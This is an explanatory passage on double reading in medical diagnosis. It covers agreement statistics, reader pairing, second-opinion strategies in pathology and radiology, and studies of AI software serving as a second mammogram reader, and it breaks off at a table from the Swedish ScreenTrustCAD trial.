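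Data from Sweden and England also show that two readers miss many of the same cancers. Gommers and colleagues compared the average sensitivity of single readers with that of pairs, counting a cancer as found if either reader flagged it. Sensitivity rose from 63.0% to 70.3% in Sweden, from 78.2% to 83.0% in England and from 70.2% to 81.6% in Norway. If the readers' misses had been independent, the pairs would have reached about 86%, 95% and 91%. Interval cancers that were not visible at screening account for part of the shortfall, especially in England, where women wait three years between screens.

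Norway's larger gain may come from its low threshold for flagging. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, a radiologist can miss a cancer by not noticing it or by noticing it and judging it harmless. A Norwegian radiologist who notices a lesion and thinks it probably benign gives it a score of 2, which sends it to the meeting for discussion. In a plain recall-or-not system, the same opinion counts as an all-clear. The low threshold also leads to more discussion, since Norwegian pairs disagreed on 5.6% of examinations, compared with 2.3% in Sweden and 3.0% in England.

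### What agreement and kappa measure

Hospitals often judge the quality of their readers by how well they agree. Here are two readers' decisions on 1,000 screens:

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| First reader does not recall | 15 | 950 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The readers agree on 970 screens, or 97%. But most women are healthy and most decisions are all-clears, so even readers who decided at random would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

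kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader recalls 3.5% of the women. By chance alone, both would recall 0.1% of the women (0.035 × 0.035) and both would clear 93.1% (0.965 × 0.965), so they would agree on 93.2%. They actually agree on 97.0%, which gives a kappa of (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

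The correction is useful because a reader who never recalled anyone would agree with the first reader on 965 of the 1,000 screens, nearly as many as the real second reader, but would have a kappa of 0. Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common recalls are. If both readers recalled 485 women, neither recalled another 485, and each recalled 15 whom the other did not, they would again agree on 97% of the screens, but kappa would be 0.94. The readers in Martiniussen's study agreed on about 92.6% of screens, with a kappa of about 0.40. Comparing that kappa with one from a clinic where half the patients are ill would reveal little about which readers are more consistent.

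Neither percent agreement nor kappa measures accuracy. Suppose 6 of the 1,000 women have cancer. Both readers found every cancer if all six are among the 20 women they both recalled, and missed every cancer if all six are among the 950 women neither recalled. Agreement is 97% and kappa is 0.56 in both cases, because the table doesn't record which women had cancer.

Some evidence points the other way. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed that people who agree more with their peers tend to be more accurate. The correlation between average agreement and accuracy was 0.56 among 101 radiologists who read 155 mammograms and 0.83 among 40 dermatologists who judged skin lesions.

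If two people are right with probabilities p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p1 × p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2). If a colleague is right 80% of the time, a reader who is right 90% of the time will agree with that colleague on 74% of cases, and a reader who is right 60% of the time will agree on only 56%. Good readers agree more often because they converge on the correct answer, while weak readers make different errors.

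The result reverses on cases that most readers get wrong, such as cancers that most radiologists overlook. When the colleague is right on only 20% of cases, the better reader agrees with the colleague on 26% and the weaker one on 44%. Kurvers et al. call these cases "wicked", and in their data agreement on them did not correlate with accuracy. A service could reasonably use average agreement to identify readers who need training, but agreement on a single all-clear is weak reassurance if a cancer would be hard to see.

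### Which readers gain most from each other

The identity suggests pairing readers who make few errors and make them on different cases. Because strong readers cannot read everything, a service must also spread them across pairs. Suppose two of its four readers each miss 10% of cancers and the other two each miss 40%, all independently. Pairing each strong reader with a weak one leaves 4% of cancers missed by both readers. Pairing the strong readers together and the weak readers together leaves 1% and 16%, an average of 8.5%.

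In practice, choosing which readers to pair brings little benefit. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, sorted readers from Sweden, England and Norway by how many cancers they found and how many women they flagged. Across 3.6 million examinations, neither pairing similar readers nor pairing opposite ones gave results significantly different from random pairing.

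Real examinations have only two readers each, so the team's 2024 model simulated the pairings that had never occurred. Pairing readers with similar sensitivity lowered the English pairs' sensitivity from 85.4% to 81.2%. Pairing opposites was no better than pairing readers at random. The only improvement came from pairing readers with similar false-positive rates, which reduced the number of healthy women flagged by 3% to 5% without significantly changing sensitivity. Such pairs tend to raise fewer separate false alarms, which leaves fewer cases for arbitration. The model did not include arbitration, so the effect on final recalls is unknown.

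Weak readers gain the most from a partner. In the 2009 Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, reading in pairs raised the lowest sensitivity among the eight radiologists by 10.5 percentage points and the highest by only 2. The average rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, and might have risen further if the second readers had been unable to see the first opinion. Pairing also makes a patient's chance of detection depend less on which radiologist is on duty. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, similarly found that combining five experts' decisions cut the variation in sensitivity by 52% for breast cancer and 54% for skin cancer.

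Larger groups can also ease the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. With two readers, a service can only choose whether a recall takes one vote or two, but more readers allow it to set the threshold more finely. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, drew random groups from 101 American radiologists who had independently read 182 test mammograms. A single radiologist found 76.2% of the cancers on average and flagged 33.6% of the women without cancer. Depending on how many votes a recall required, groups of five could find 86.1% of the cancers with about the same false alarm rate, or cut that rate to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers as a single radiologist. Gains levelled off at around nine readers.

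Shared errors limited these groups too. Five equally good readers with independent errors, deciding by majority, would have found about 91% of the cancers and flagged only about 21% of the healthy women. They would have improved both figures at once, each by more than the actual groups improved either one alone. The size of the actual groups' gain may also not carry over to real screening, where radiologists flag around 4% or 5% of healthy women, not a third as in the study.

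Wolf's groups beat even their best member on average, but a study of more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, found that combining opinions beats the best doctor only when the doctors are similarly accurate. If three independent readers each err on 20% of cases, their majority vote errs on about 10%. If one errs on 10% and the other two on 40%, the majority errs on about 21%, twice as often as the best reader alone, because the two weaker readers can outvote the stronger one. Double reading with recall of every flagged woman avoids this problem for missed cancers, since a weak partner cannot cancel a strong reader's recall. Arbitration can reintroduce the problem if the arbitrator is less able than the reader who saw the cancer.

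Pooling also helps outside breast screening. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) reports better accuracy on X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) covers written cases for which each physician listed possible diagnoses. Combined lists from as few as two physicians outperformed individuals, and groups of non-specialists outperformed single specialists in the specialists' own fields.

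Since five readings of every image would be expensive, Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two independent readers and asking more only if those two disagree. This would save most of the cost and give difficult disagreements fuller consideration than a single arbitrator can. But a cancer that both first readers missed would never reach the larger group.

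## Choosing cases for a second opinion in pathology and general radiology

Outside screening, few departments can have two specialists judge every case. In a survey of American laboratories, a second pathologist reviewed 6.6% of tissue cases before the report went out (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*). Norwegian radiologists reported double reading about a third of their examinations (Geijer and Geijer, 2018, *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*).

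Besides using the first reader's doubts or random draws, departments can select cases by the first diagnosis or by the type of specimen or examination. About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a written policy, and most of these policies require a second review of any new diagnosis of invasive cancer. This is one of the weakest ways of finding errors, although it seems sensible because the diagnosis leads to major treatment.

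### How 115 pathologists judged the same biopsies

Pathologists classify breast biopsies by severity, from benign tissue through atypia (abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) to invasive cancer. The changes under the microscope are continuous, so pathologists can see the same cells and still assign them to different categories.

Elmore's team took one slide from each of 240 biopsies and gave 60 of the slides to each of 115 practising pathologists. The team then compared the resulting 6,900 diagnoses with reference diagnoses from a panel of three experienced breast pathologists.

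| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologist agreed | Pathologist's diagnosis more severe | Pathologist's diagnosis less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, 24.7% of the diagnoses differed from the panel's. This result caused much public alarm and professional annoyance when the team published it in 2015, as CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* recounts. Some of the annoyance was fair, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4% to 10% of real breast biopsies, and the pathologists could not ask for the extra slides or special stains they would request at work. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018), which applied the same pathologists' readings to the mix of cases in American practice, put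 agreement after a single reading at 92.2%.

The figures for each category are more informative than the total, because a single reading is rarely wrong for a woman with invasive cancer but is wrong about half the time for a woman with atypia.

### When the correct answer is itself an opinion

In breast screening, readers can eventually check their judgment against whether a cancer appears within a few years. A diagnosis of atypia can't be checked this way, because it leads to surgery, drugs or closer monitoring, all of which change what would have happened. Elmore and colleagues therefore had to use expert opinion as their standard.

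The three experts judged all 240 cases separately, agreed unanimously on 180 (75%), and settled the rest in meetings. Before those meetings, an individual expert matched the eventual consensus on 90% of all cases and 80% of the atypia cases. An equally skilled outsider would probably match it less often, since the panel members helped set the consensus they were measured against.

The researchers tested whether their results depended on the panel's diagnoses. In 17 cases, the experts had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the one most participants gave. Using the participants' diagnosis in those cases changed the results little. This supports the overall rate but doesn't show that the panel was right, and nobody has shown that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' later health better than the participants' do.

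These studies count a diagnosis as an error when it differs from the expert panel's, and as corrected when a second opinion moves it towards the panel's. If most ordinary pathologists would disagree with the panel about a slide, consulting more of them moves the result further from the panel's diagnosis. Kurvers and colleagues called such cases "wicked" in their work on groups of doctors.

### What each selection rule catches

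Elmore and colleagues used the 6,900 diagnoses to simulate twelve strategies for obtaining second opinions. They took every possible ordered trio of pathologists who had judged the same slide, more than 5 million trios. When a strategy called for a second opinion, they compared the first two diagnoses. If those differed, they added the third pathologist's diagnosis and took the majority, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed. All three pathologists had judged the slide independently, which is stricter than normal practice, where only about half of pathologists say they hide their diagnosis from the colleague they consult.

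A second opinion on every case reduced disagreement with the panel from 24.7% to 18.1%. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and those that were too mild from 14.8% to 12.1%. Patients' results also depended less on who read their slides. Agreement between two readings of the same biopsy rose from 70.4% for single readings to 79.3% for readings that included second opinions. Atypia remained difficult. The first two pathologists disagreed on 56% of atypia readings, and more than 34% of the final diagnoses still differed from the panel's under all twelve strategies.

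Reviewing only diagnoses of invasive cancer, as most laboratory policies require, barely reduced disagreement, from 24.7% to 23.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Pathologists rarely call something invasive cancer when it isn't, so most of the diagnoses reviewed under this rule don't need correcting. The rule may still be defensible, because the simulation counted all errors equally, and one false diagnosis of invasive cancer can harm a woman far more than several disputes over atypia.

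Reviewing every first diagnosis of atypia or worse did more, cutting the share of benign biopsies that ended up with too severe a diagnosis from 12.9% to 6.0%. But a rule like this can't help a woman whose DCIS the first pathologist called benign, because no second pathologist sees her slide.

A companion study shows how much harm that blind spot can do. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of simulation on skin biopsies of moles and melanomas, which pathologists disagree about even more than breast tissue. Each of the 187 pathologists judged 48 slides on a five-step scale, and the study again compared their diagnoses with those of a panel of three.

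| Cases that got a second opinion | Too severe | Too mild | Total differing from panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| All | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| First diagnosis was thicker invasive melanoma | 4.7% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| First diagnosis was any invasive melanoma | 3.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| First diagnosis was any melanoma, including in situ | 3.7% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| First pathologist wanted one | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
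| First pathologist wanted one or policy required it | 3.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

The three rules triggered by a melanoma diagnosis did not reduce the total number of errors. They removed some diagnoses that were too severe but added about as many that were too mild. Under these rules, two colleagues can overrule a correct melanoma diagnosis, but they never see a melanoma that the first pathologist mistook for a harmless mole. Among thin invasive melanomas, single readers gave too mild a diagnosis 48.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.4% when every diagnosis of invasive melanoma needed confirmation.

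Arbitration in breast screening is similarly one-sided, but it happens after a second reader has looked at every mammogram. In a pathology laboratory that reviews only serious diagnoses, no second reader sees the other cases.

Whether a hospital should accept this trade-off depends on which error it most wants to avoid. In the model of American practice, a second opinion on all breast biopsies gave the highest agreement with the panel (95.1%), but over-treatment was lowest when only biopsies with certain first diagnoses got one. A service mainly worried about unnecessary surgery could reasonably choose the one-sided rule. That rule seems a poor choice for melanoma, because a missed invasive tumour can kill.

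### Who gives the second opinion

The reviewer's expertise often mattered more than the selection rule. In Piepkorn's study, general pathologists working alone differed from the panel on 52.8% of skin biopsies. Getting second and third opinions on every case lowered this rate only to 50.1% when other general pathologists gave them, but to 40.7% when specialists in skin pathology did.

A single skin specialist with no second opinion differed from the panel on 40.5%. Sending the slide straight to a specialist would therefore have worked as well as using a general pathologist backed by two specialists, with fewer readings. But that would require enough specialists to read every slide, and a shortage of specialists is the usual reason for choosing cases.

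The type of error explains much of this difference. General reviewers left the share of diagnoses that were too mild almost unchanged (46.7% before review, 47.1% after), while specialist reviewers lowered it to 37.4%. General pathologists apparently tend to underrate the same lesions, at least by the panel's standard, so a second general pathologist confirms the mistake. Readers can therefore share misses even when they are choosing among more than two diagnoses.

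Breast pathology shows a similar but smaller effect. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week differed from the panel on 21.5% of cases when working alone, compared with 26.4% for those who saw fewer. When other high-volume pathologists gave second opinions on every case, the high-volume group's disagreement rate fell to 14.3%, the lowest of the twelve strategies. Elmore and colleagues doubt that this is practical for the millions of breast biopsies done each year.

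### Rechecking negative slides in cervical screening

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer faced a problem closer to that of mammography. A technician searches many thousands of cells on a slide for a few abnormal ones, and most slides are negative. A pathologist normally reviews the slides the technician flags, so the concern is abnormal slides that the technician has called negative.

American regulations require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of negative cervical smear cases, some drawn at random and some from women at higher risk. British laboratories adopted rapid review, in which a second person looks at every negative slide for a minute or so instead of examining it fully. In 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration approved two computer systems for rechecking negative slides, an early case of software choosing what people recheck. AutoPap scored each negative slide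 and sent the highest-scoring ones back to a person. PAPNET showed a person images of the most suspicious cells on a slide.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 slides marked negative, and the technician missed abnormal cells in 100 of them. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Each row requires the same total reading time if a rapid look takes a tenth as long as a full one.

| Recheck | Slides a person looks at | Misses among them | Share the person recognises | Misses found |
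|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10%, full reading | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| All negatives, rapid look | 10,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Top 10% by machine score, full reading | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

Random review, in the first row, is weak under any assumptions because a random tenth of the slides contains on average only a tenth of the misses. With the assumptions used here, rapid review does better if reviewers recognise more than 8% of misses in a quick look. Machine selection does better if the top tenth of the scores contains more than a tenth of the misses, which any score that works at all should easily achieve.

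Rapid review and machine selection fail on different slides. Rapid review tends to overlook slides with only a few abnormal cells, but someone does look at every slide again. With machine selection, nobody looks again at the 50 missed slides that the software scored low, and the laboratory's results don't show that they exist. The random draw can uncover such misses and show how common they are. If the laboratory finds 8 misses in 1,000 slides, it can estimate that it has at least 80 in 10,000. Neither of the other methods can supply this estimate on its own.

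The Pathologist's *Driving Down Diagnostic Discrepancies* reports some evidence that, in tissue pathology, reviewing known problem areas finds more discrepancies than random review does. Random review still finds serious cases. In a comparison by Raab's team, summarised by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), random review found 11 cases in which a patient had been harmed, 2 of them moderately. Focused review also found 2 cases of moderate harm.

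American pathologists have not settled on one rule for choosing cases to review. *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (Nakhleh, Nosé and colleagues, 2016), a guideline from two professional bodies, recommends that every laboratory set up a procedure for case review, because reviews detect errors. Paxton reports that the panel drew on 137 articles and that one of its two questions was which ways of selecting cases work best. A department can follow the guideline by selecting a specimen type, such as breast biopsies, or a disease, such as precancerous changes in the gullet.

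### Second readings in general radiology

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading outside screening, excluding those that only concerned trainees. The second radiologist differed from the first on 0.4% to 22% of reports. Much of that range comes from which examinations were re-read and who re-read them. Neuroradiologists who re-read 1,081 emergency head scans found clinically significant errors in 0.4%, while specialists at a children's hospital who re-read 773 referred examinations had major disagreements with 22% of the reports. Where a final diagnosis later became available, the specialist had been more accurate in 90% of cases.

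One of the oldest studies in the review is also its most careful test of rules for combining readings. In 1978, Hessel's team had eight radiologists independently read 100 chest X-rays and then combined their readings in various ways. The best method resembled arbitration, with a third radiologist's reading used for every dispute, except that the third radiologist had read the X-ray without knowing what was in dispute. This method cut errors by 37%, leaving nearly two thirds of them, and increased correct interpretations by 18%. It also raised the cost of each error-free interpretation by 19%.

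Letting the two readers discuss a case can lose much of the benefit of a second reading. In a Dutch study of lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays, single readers found 33% of the cancers. Two independent readers found 46% if either one's suspicion counted, but they also raised more false alarms (specificity fell from 92% to 87%). Two readers who had to agree on a joint answer raised no extra false alarms but found 37%, losing 9 of the 13 percentage points that the second independent reader had added.

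Adding readers also doesn't guarantee that every finding is caught when an image can contain many. A French team re-read whole-body scans of 177 accident victims and found 157 missed injuries, most of them minor, in 85 patients. The second reader had also missed injuries in 14 patients.

In Norway, radiologists decide which examinations a colleague should read again. Lauritzen's team found that the second reader made clinically important changes to 14% of 1,071 abdominal CT reports and 9% of 1,023 chest CT reports. Reports on urgent examinations needed important changes more often. Abdominal reports also needed them more often when the second reader was a specialist in abdominal imaging, and less often when the first reader was.

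In peer review, a department selects finished reports, ideally at random, and has a colleague read the images again without anyone having requested a second opinion. Three large quality programmes in the review found disagreement rates of 2.7% (among 11,222 examinations), 3% (among 3,763) and 4.4% (among 11,094). These rates are well below the Norwegian figures, which suggests that radiologists do request second opinions on cases where disagreement is more likely. The comparison is loose because the programmes covered different examinations and defined disagreement differently.

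Peer review may also understate errors. In ordinary practice, the reviewer can usually see the first report, and English mammography data show that second readers who can see that a colleague has recalled a patient are more likely to do the same. The measured error rate also depends on the reviewer's skill. In an American study of after-hours body scans, core members of the abdominal imaging team found major discrepancies in 4.4% of reports, while colleagues who worked in that team only part of the time found them in 2.0%.

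Even taken at face value, these rates do not show how many errors are in reports for which radiologists do not request a second reading. Suppose 14% of requested second readings and 3% of all other reports contain an important error. If radiologists request a second reading for one report in ten, about two thirds of the errors are in the other reports. If they request one for one report in three, the share is about 30%. Lauritzen's studies do not show the actual share, because nobody re-read the examinations that the first radiologist felt sure of.

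Geijer and Geijer concluded that double reading everything is probably not worth the working hours, and that departments might do better to reserve it for high-risk types of examination. They also saw value in having specialists read within their own field. The pathology results support the same approach.

### What a reader's own doubt finds and misses

The breast and skin pathology studies can show which errors would be missed if pathologists sought second opinions only when in doubt, because every slide had a reference diagnosis. For each breast slide, the pathologists recorded how difficult it was, how confident they were, and whether they would want a second opinion. Each of these answers could be used to decide which slides get a second opinion.

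| Sign of doubt | Share of readings | Differed from panel, with doubt | Differed from panel, without doubt | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a second opinion | 36% | 37% | 18% | about 53% |
| Rated the case difficult | 30% | 38% | 19% | about 46% |
| Had low confidence | 18% | 40% | 21% | about 30% |

Readings with any of these signs of doubt were about twice as likely to be wrong as the others. The pathologists' own requests covered 36% of the readings but only about 53% of the errors, compared with the 36% that a random selection of the same size would contain. The remaining errors, roughly 800 of some 1,700, came from readings on which the pathologist saw no need for a second opinion. A stricter definition of doubt slightly raises the error rate in the flagged group but leaves many more errors outside it.

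Pathologists wanted a second opinion on 66% of the cases they called atypia, the diagnosis with the highest error rate, but on only 20% of those they called invasive cancer. Their laboratories' policies would not have required 71% of the second opinions they wanted. If a laboratory has to choose, its pathologists' judgement is a better way to select cases for a second opinion than a rule about invasive cancer.

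Selecting cases by the pathologist's doubt works better than the table suggests when judged by final diagnoses. On skin biopsies, the pathologists wanted a second opinion for 43% of readings. Reviewing only those readings lowered disagreement with the panel from 47.9% to 45.5%, about three quarters of the reduction achieved by reviewing every case. For breast biopsies, reviewing the cases where the pathologist wanted a second opinion or a policy required one lowered disagreement to 19.2%, achieving more than 80% of the full reduction. The remaining differences between selective and universal review are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

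Checking about half of the errors could bring most of the possible improvement, probably because a second pathologist with similar training finds the same wrong answers just as convincing and tends to repeat the first one's confident errors. Elmore and colleagues found that second opinions helped even when the first pathologist had no doubts, but helped less. The small extra gain from reviewing every case therefore does not mean that confident readings contain few errors, since errors remain among them even after review.

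If a department has ordinary colleagues re-read a sample of confident cases and they rarely disagree, that is therefore only weak evidence that the original diagnoses were correct. Review by someone with more expertise is a better test. The skin specialists, for example, corrected mild diagnoses that general pathologists had confirmed.

Some pathologists are also better than others at sensing when they are wrong, and these pathologists are more likely to ask for help with their incorrect diagnoses than with their correct ones, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Are pathologists self-aware of their diagnostic accuracy* (2022), a summary of research on the same breast and skin readings. A laboratory that relies on requests alone therefore gives the least protection to patients whose pathologist lacks this skill. It cannot identify such pathologists by counting requests, because someone who rarely asks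 may be either highly accurate or overconfident.

Experience does not eliminate overconfidence. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* found it at every stage of training, and medical students were the worst judges of their own accuracy. On ten melanoma cases, participants were right 62.8% of the time, while their confidence averaged 69.2%. Only four participants diagnosed all ten correctly, two of them fully qualified dermatologists and two still in training. The average gap of about six points is modest and doesn't show whether participants were least sure of the cases they got wrong. But in 12.1% of the melanoma readings, the participant missed the diagnosis and recommended doing nothing further, which leaves no occasion for a second opinion.

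## AI as one of the two readers

People with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. An AI system learns from images differently, so it might detect cancers that two radiologists would both miss, and in breast screening it does detect some of them. But when AI replaces the second reader, people still settle its disagreements with the first reader, and in a large British study they dismissed most of the extra cancers it had flagged.

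### How the design works

One person reads the mammogram as usual, and the AI reads the same images separately. A suspicion score above the threshold counts as a vote for recall. If neither reader finds anything, the woman gets her all-clear after one human reading instead of two. If they disagree, human arbitrators decide, as they would for two human readers. (Other designs, such as that of Sweden's MASAI trial, use the AI's score to decide how many people read a case.)

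An AI differs from a human second reader in ways that matter for arbitration. It does not copy the first reader's decision, and a service can make it flag more or fewer women by moving the threshold. Human readers compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, but the Google system in the British studies described below does not. It draws boxes around suspicious areas but gives no score or reason, so arbitrators must work out what it responded to.

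*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled six studies of AI as an independent reader. Cancer detection was about the same as with two human readers (risk ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05). However, in three of the six studies, nobody arbitrated the AI's disagreements. The researchers instead used the original arbitrator's decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second radiologist's. Under this method, the AI cannot get credit for finding a cancer that both radiologists missed, because the second radiologist's all-clear always overrules the AI's flag. To measure what the AI adds, researchers need people to arbitrate its flags.

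### What British arbitrators did with the AI's flags

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a second reader on old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. They left out 4,354 women whose images the AI could not process, for instance because of breast implants, and 44 whose records were incomplete or contradictory. Google staff took part in the study.

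The team compared two arms using the same 45,602 women. The human arm used the first and second readers' original decisions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Whenever a centre's rules required arbitration, two people from a group of 22 NHS readers judged the case together. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall. The pairs made 8,732 decisions, none of which affected a woman's care. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms first, then at the original readers' opinions and, in the AI arm, at the AI's boxes.

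Over 39 months, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original service had found 352 of these cancers at screening, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screen. The table gives the share of each group that at least one reader flagged, and the share still marked for recall after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
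|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 44 interval cancers and the human arm 21. After arbitration, 12 and 8 remained. Of the cancers found at the next screen, the AI arm flagged 50 more than the human arm before arbitration, but only 6 more after it. Overall, the AI arm caught 356 of the 723 cancers (49.2%) and the human arm 347 (48.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, the AI could replace the second reader without a loss in accuracy, but it did not lead to earlier diagnoses.

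These sensitivities look low beside the 82% that Cooper and colleagues measured in England because Warren's team also counted cancers that nobody found until the next screen, three years later. The human arm scored 100% on screen-detected cancers because the service could only have found a cancer at screening if one of the original readers had flagged it, so that row favours the human arm. The interval cancers favour the AI arm because the original service had found none of them. The total of 723 is the fairest basis for comparison.

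### Fewer readings and more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings. The reduction was 46% once the team added back the women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall (from 2,558 to 3,125). The second centre had less room for an increase because it was already arbitrating recalls on which both readers agreed.

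Copying by human second readers may explain part of the rise at the first centre. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same London services, lists their second readers as unblinded. Unblinded readers seem to copy some of their colleagues' recalls, which keeps those cases out of arbitration. An AI that reads independently doesn't copy recalls, so more of those cases may go to arbitration.

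Warren's team assumed that one arbitration takes as long as five readings. On that assumption, the published counts imply that total reading time fell by about a third at each centre, although the team reports falls of 36% and 44%. Kelly and colleagues used the same assumption for five British services and estimated a 32% saving, with 60% more arbitrations. A service may find the saving hard to use if its radiographers can do ordinary readings but only its radiologists arbitrate.

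The increase in arbitrations varies widely between studies. Sossavi and colleagues list an Australian simulation in which arbitrations rose by 305% at one threshold and 113% at a stricter one. In a Danish simulation, a stricter threshold reduced the rise from 78% to 38%, but it also lowered detection from 5.5 to 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women (two human readers had found 5.7). A service can therefore limit arbitrations by making the AI less sensitive, but it would then miss some of the cancers it uses the AI to find.

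All these savings depend on two people already reading every case. In a hospital department where most examinations are read by only one radiologist, an AI reader would have no second reading to replace. It would add arbitrations, and any benefit would have to come from the errors it caught.

### Why arbitrators overruled correct flags

Warren's arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original service had found cancer in 13 of them at screening, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screen.

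Specialists outside the study had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of these women. The AI's boxes compared with those locations as follows:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the AI correctly flagged the women but marked the wrong spot. Arbitrators who saw nothing suspicious in the box were correct about that spot. Recalling these women might not have helped them, because an assessment clinic concentrates on the area flagged as suspicious and could have found it harmless.

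The figure of 32.4% of interval cancers flagged before arbitration therefore overstates how many the AI arm had detected. The AI alone flagged 27% of the interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. Other reviews show the same gap between flagging a cancer and locating it. Moshina and colleagues reviewed 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, and an AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Of the ten interval cancers in that study with an intermediate or elevated AI score, the AI had marked the true site in three.

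That still leaves 48 women whose cancer the AI had marked. Earlier mammograms may have misled the arbitrators in some of these cases. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. A spot that has not changed in three years usually looks harmless to a reader, and the arbitrators knew that the AI had not compared the new images with earlier ones. The AI's false marks may also have made the arbitrators trust it less. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

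Of the 21 arbitrators who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, which are specks of calcium that are often harmless. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, although all had trained on 100 cases that showed the AI's decision beside the correct answer.

Trusting the AI more would, alone, have caused many unnecessary recalls. The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, 74% of the healthy women it had flagged. If they had accepted every flag they overruled, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, or more than 40 for each cancer the AI had located. The Dutch second readers in Coolen and colleagues' study caused six or seven unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer.

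The arbitrators also seem to have been unable to tell the later cancers from false alarms. At the centre that arbitrated every recall, they saw 63 women in the AI arm whose cancers surfaced only later, and recalled 15 (24%). They also recalled about a quarter of the healthy women sent to them. Of the 182 women with screen-detected cancers, they recalled 166 (91%). Arbitration of this kind works well for cancers that already look like cancer to a person, but a service most needs a different kind of reader for the ones that don't.

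Warren and colleagues suggest several changes, none of which the study tested, that might help arbitrators separate correct AI flags from false ones. The software could give a confidence value for each box, name the type of abnormality and take earlier mammograms into account. Arbitrators could get feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. A service could also send women with very high AI scores straight to the clinic, so that nobody could overrule the strongest flags.

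### Whether Swedish radiologists distrusted the AI

The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested an AI reader in a working service, where the decisions affected patients. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report the trial in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, and none of the three could see the others' decisions. If any of them flagged a case, two radiologists looked at the AI's score and markings, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Lunit, the Korean company that makes the software, paid part of the costs.

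Since every woman had all three readings, the team could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
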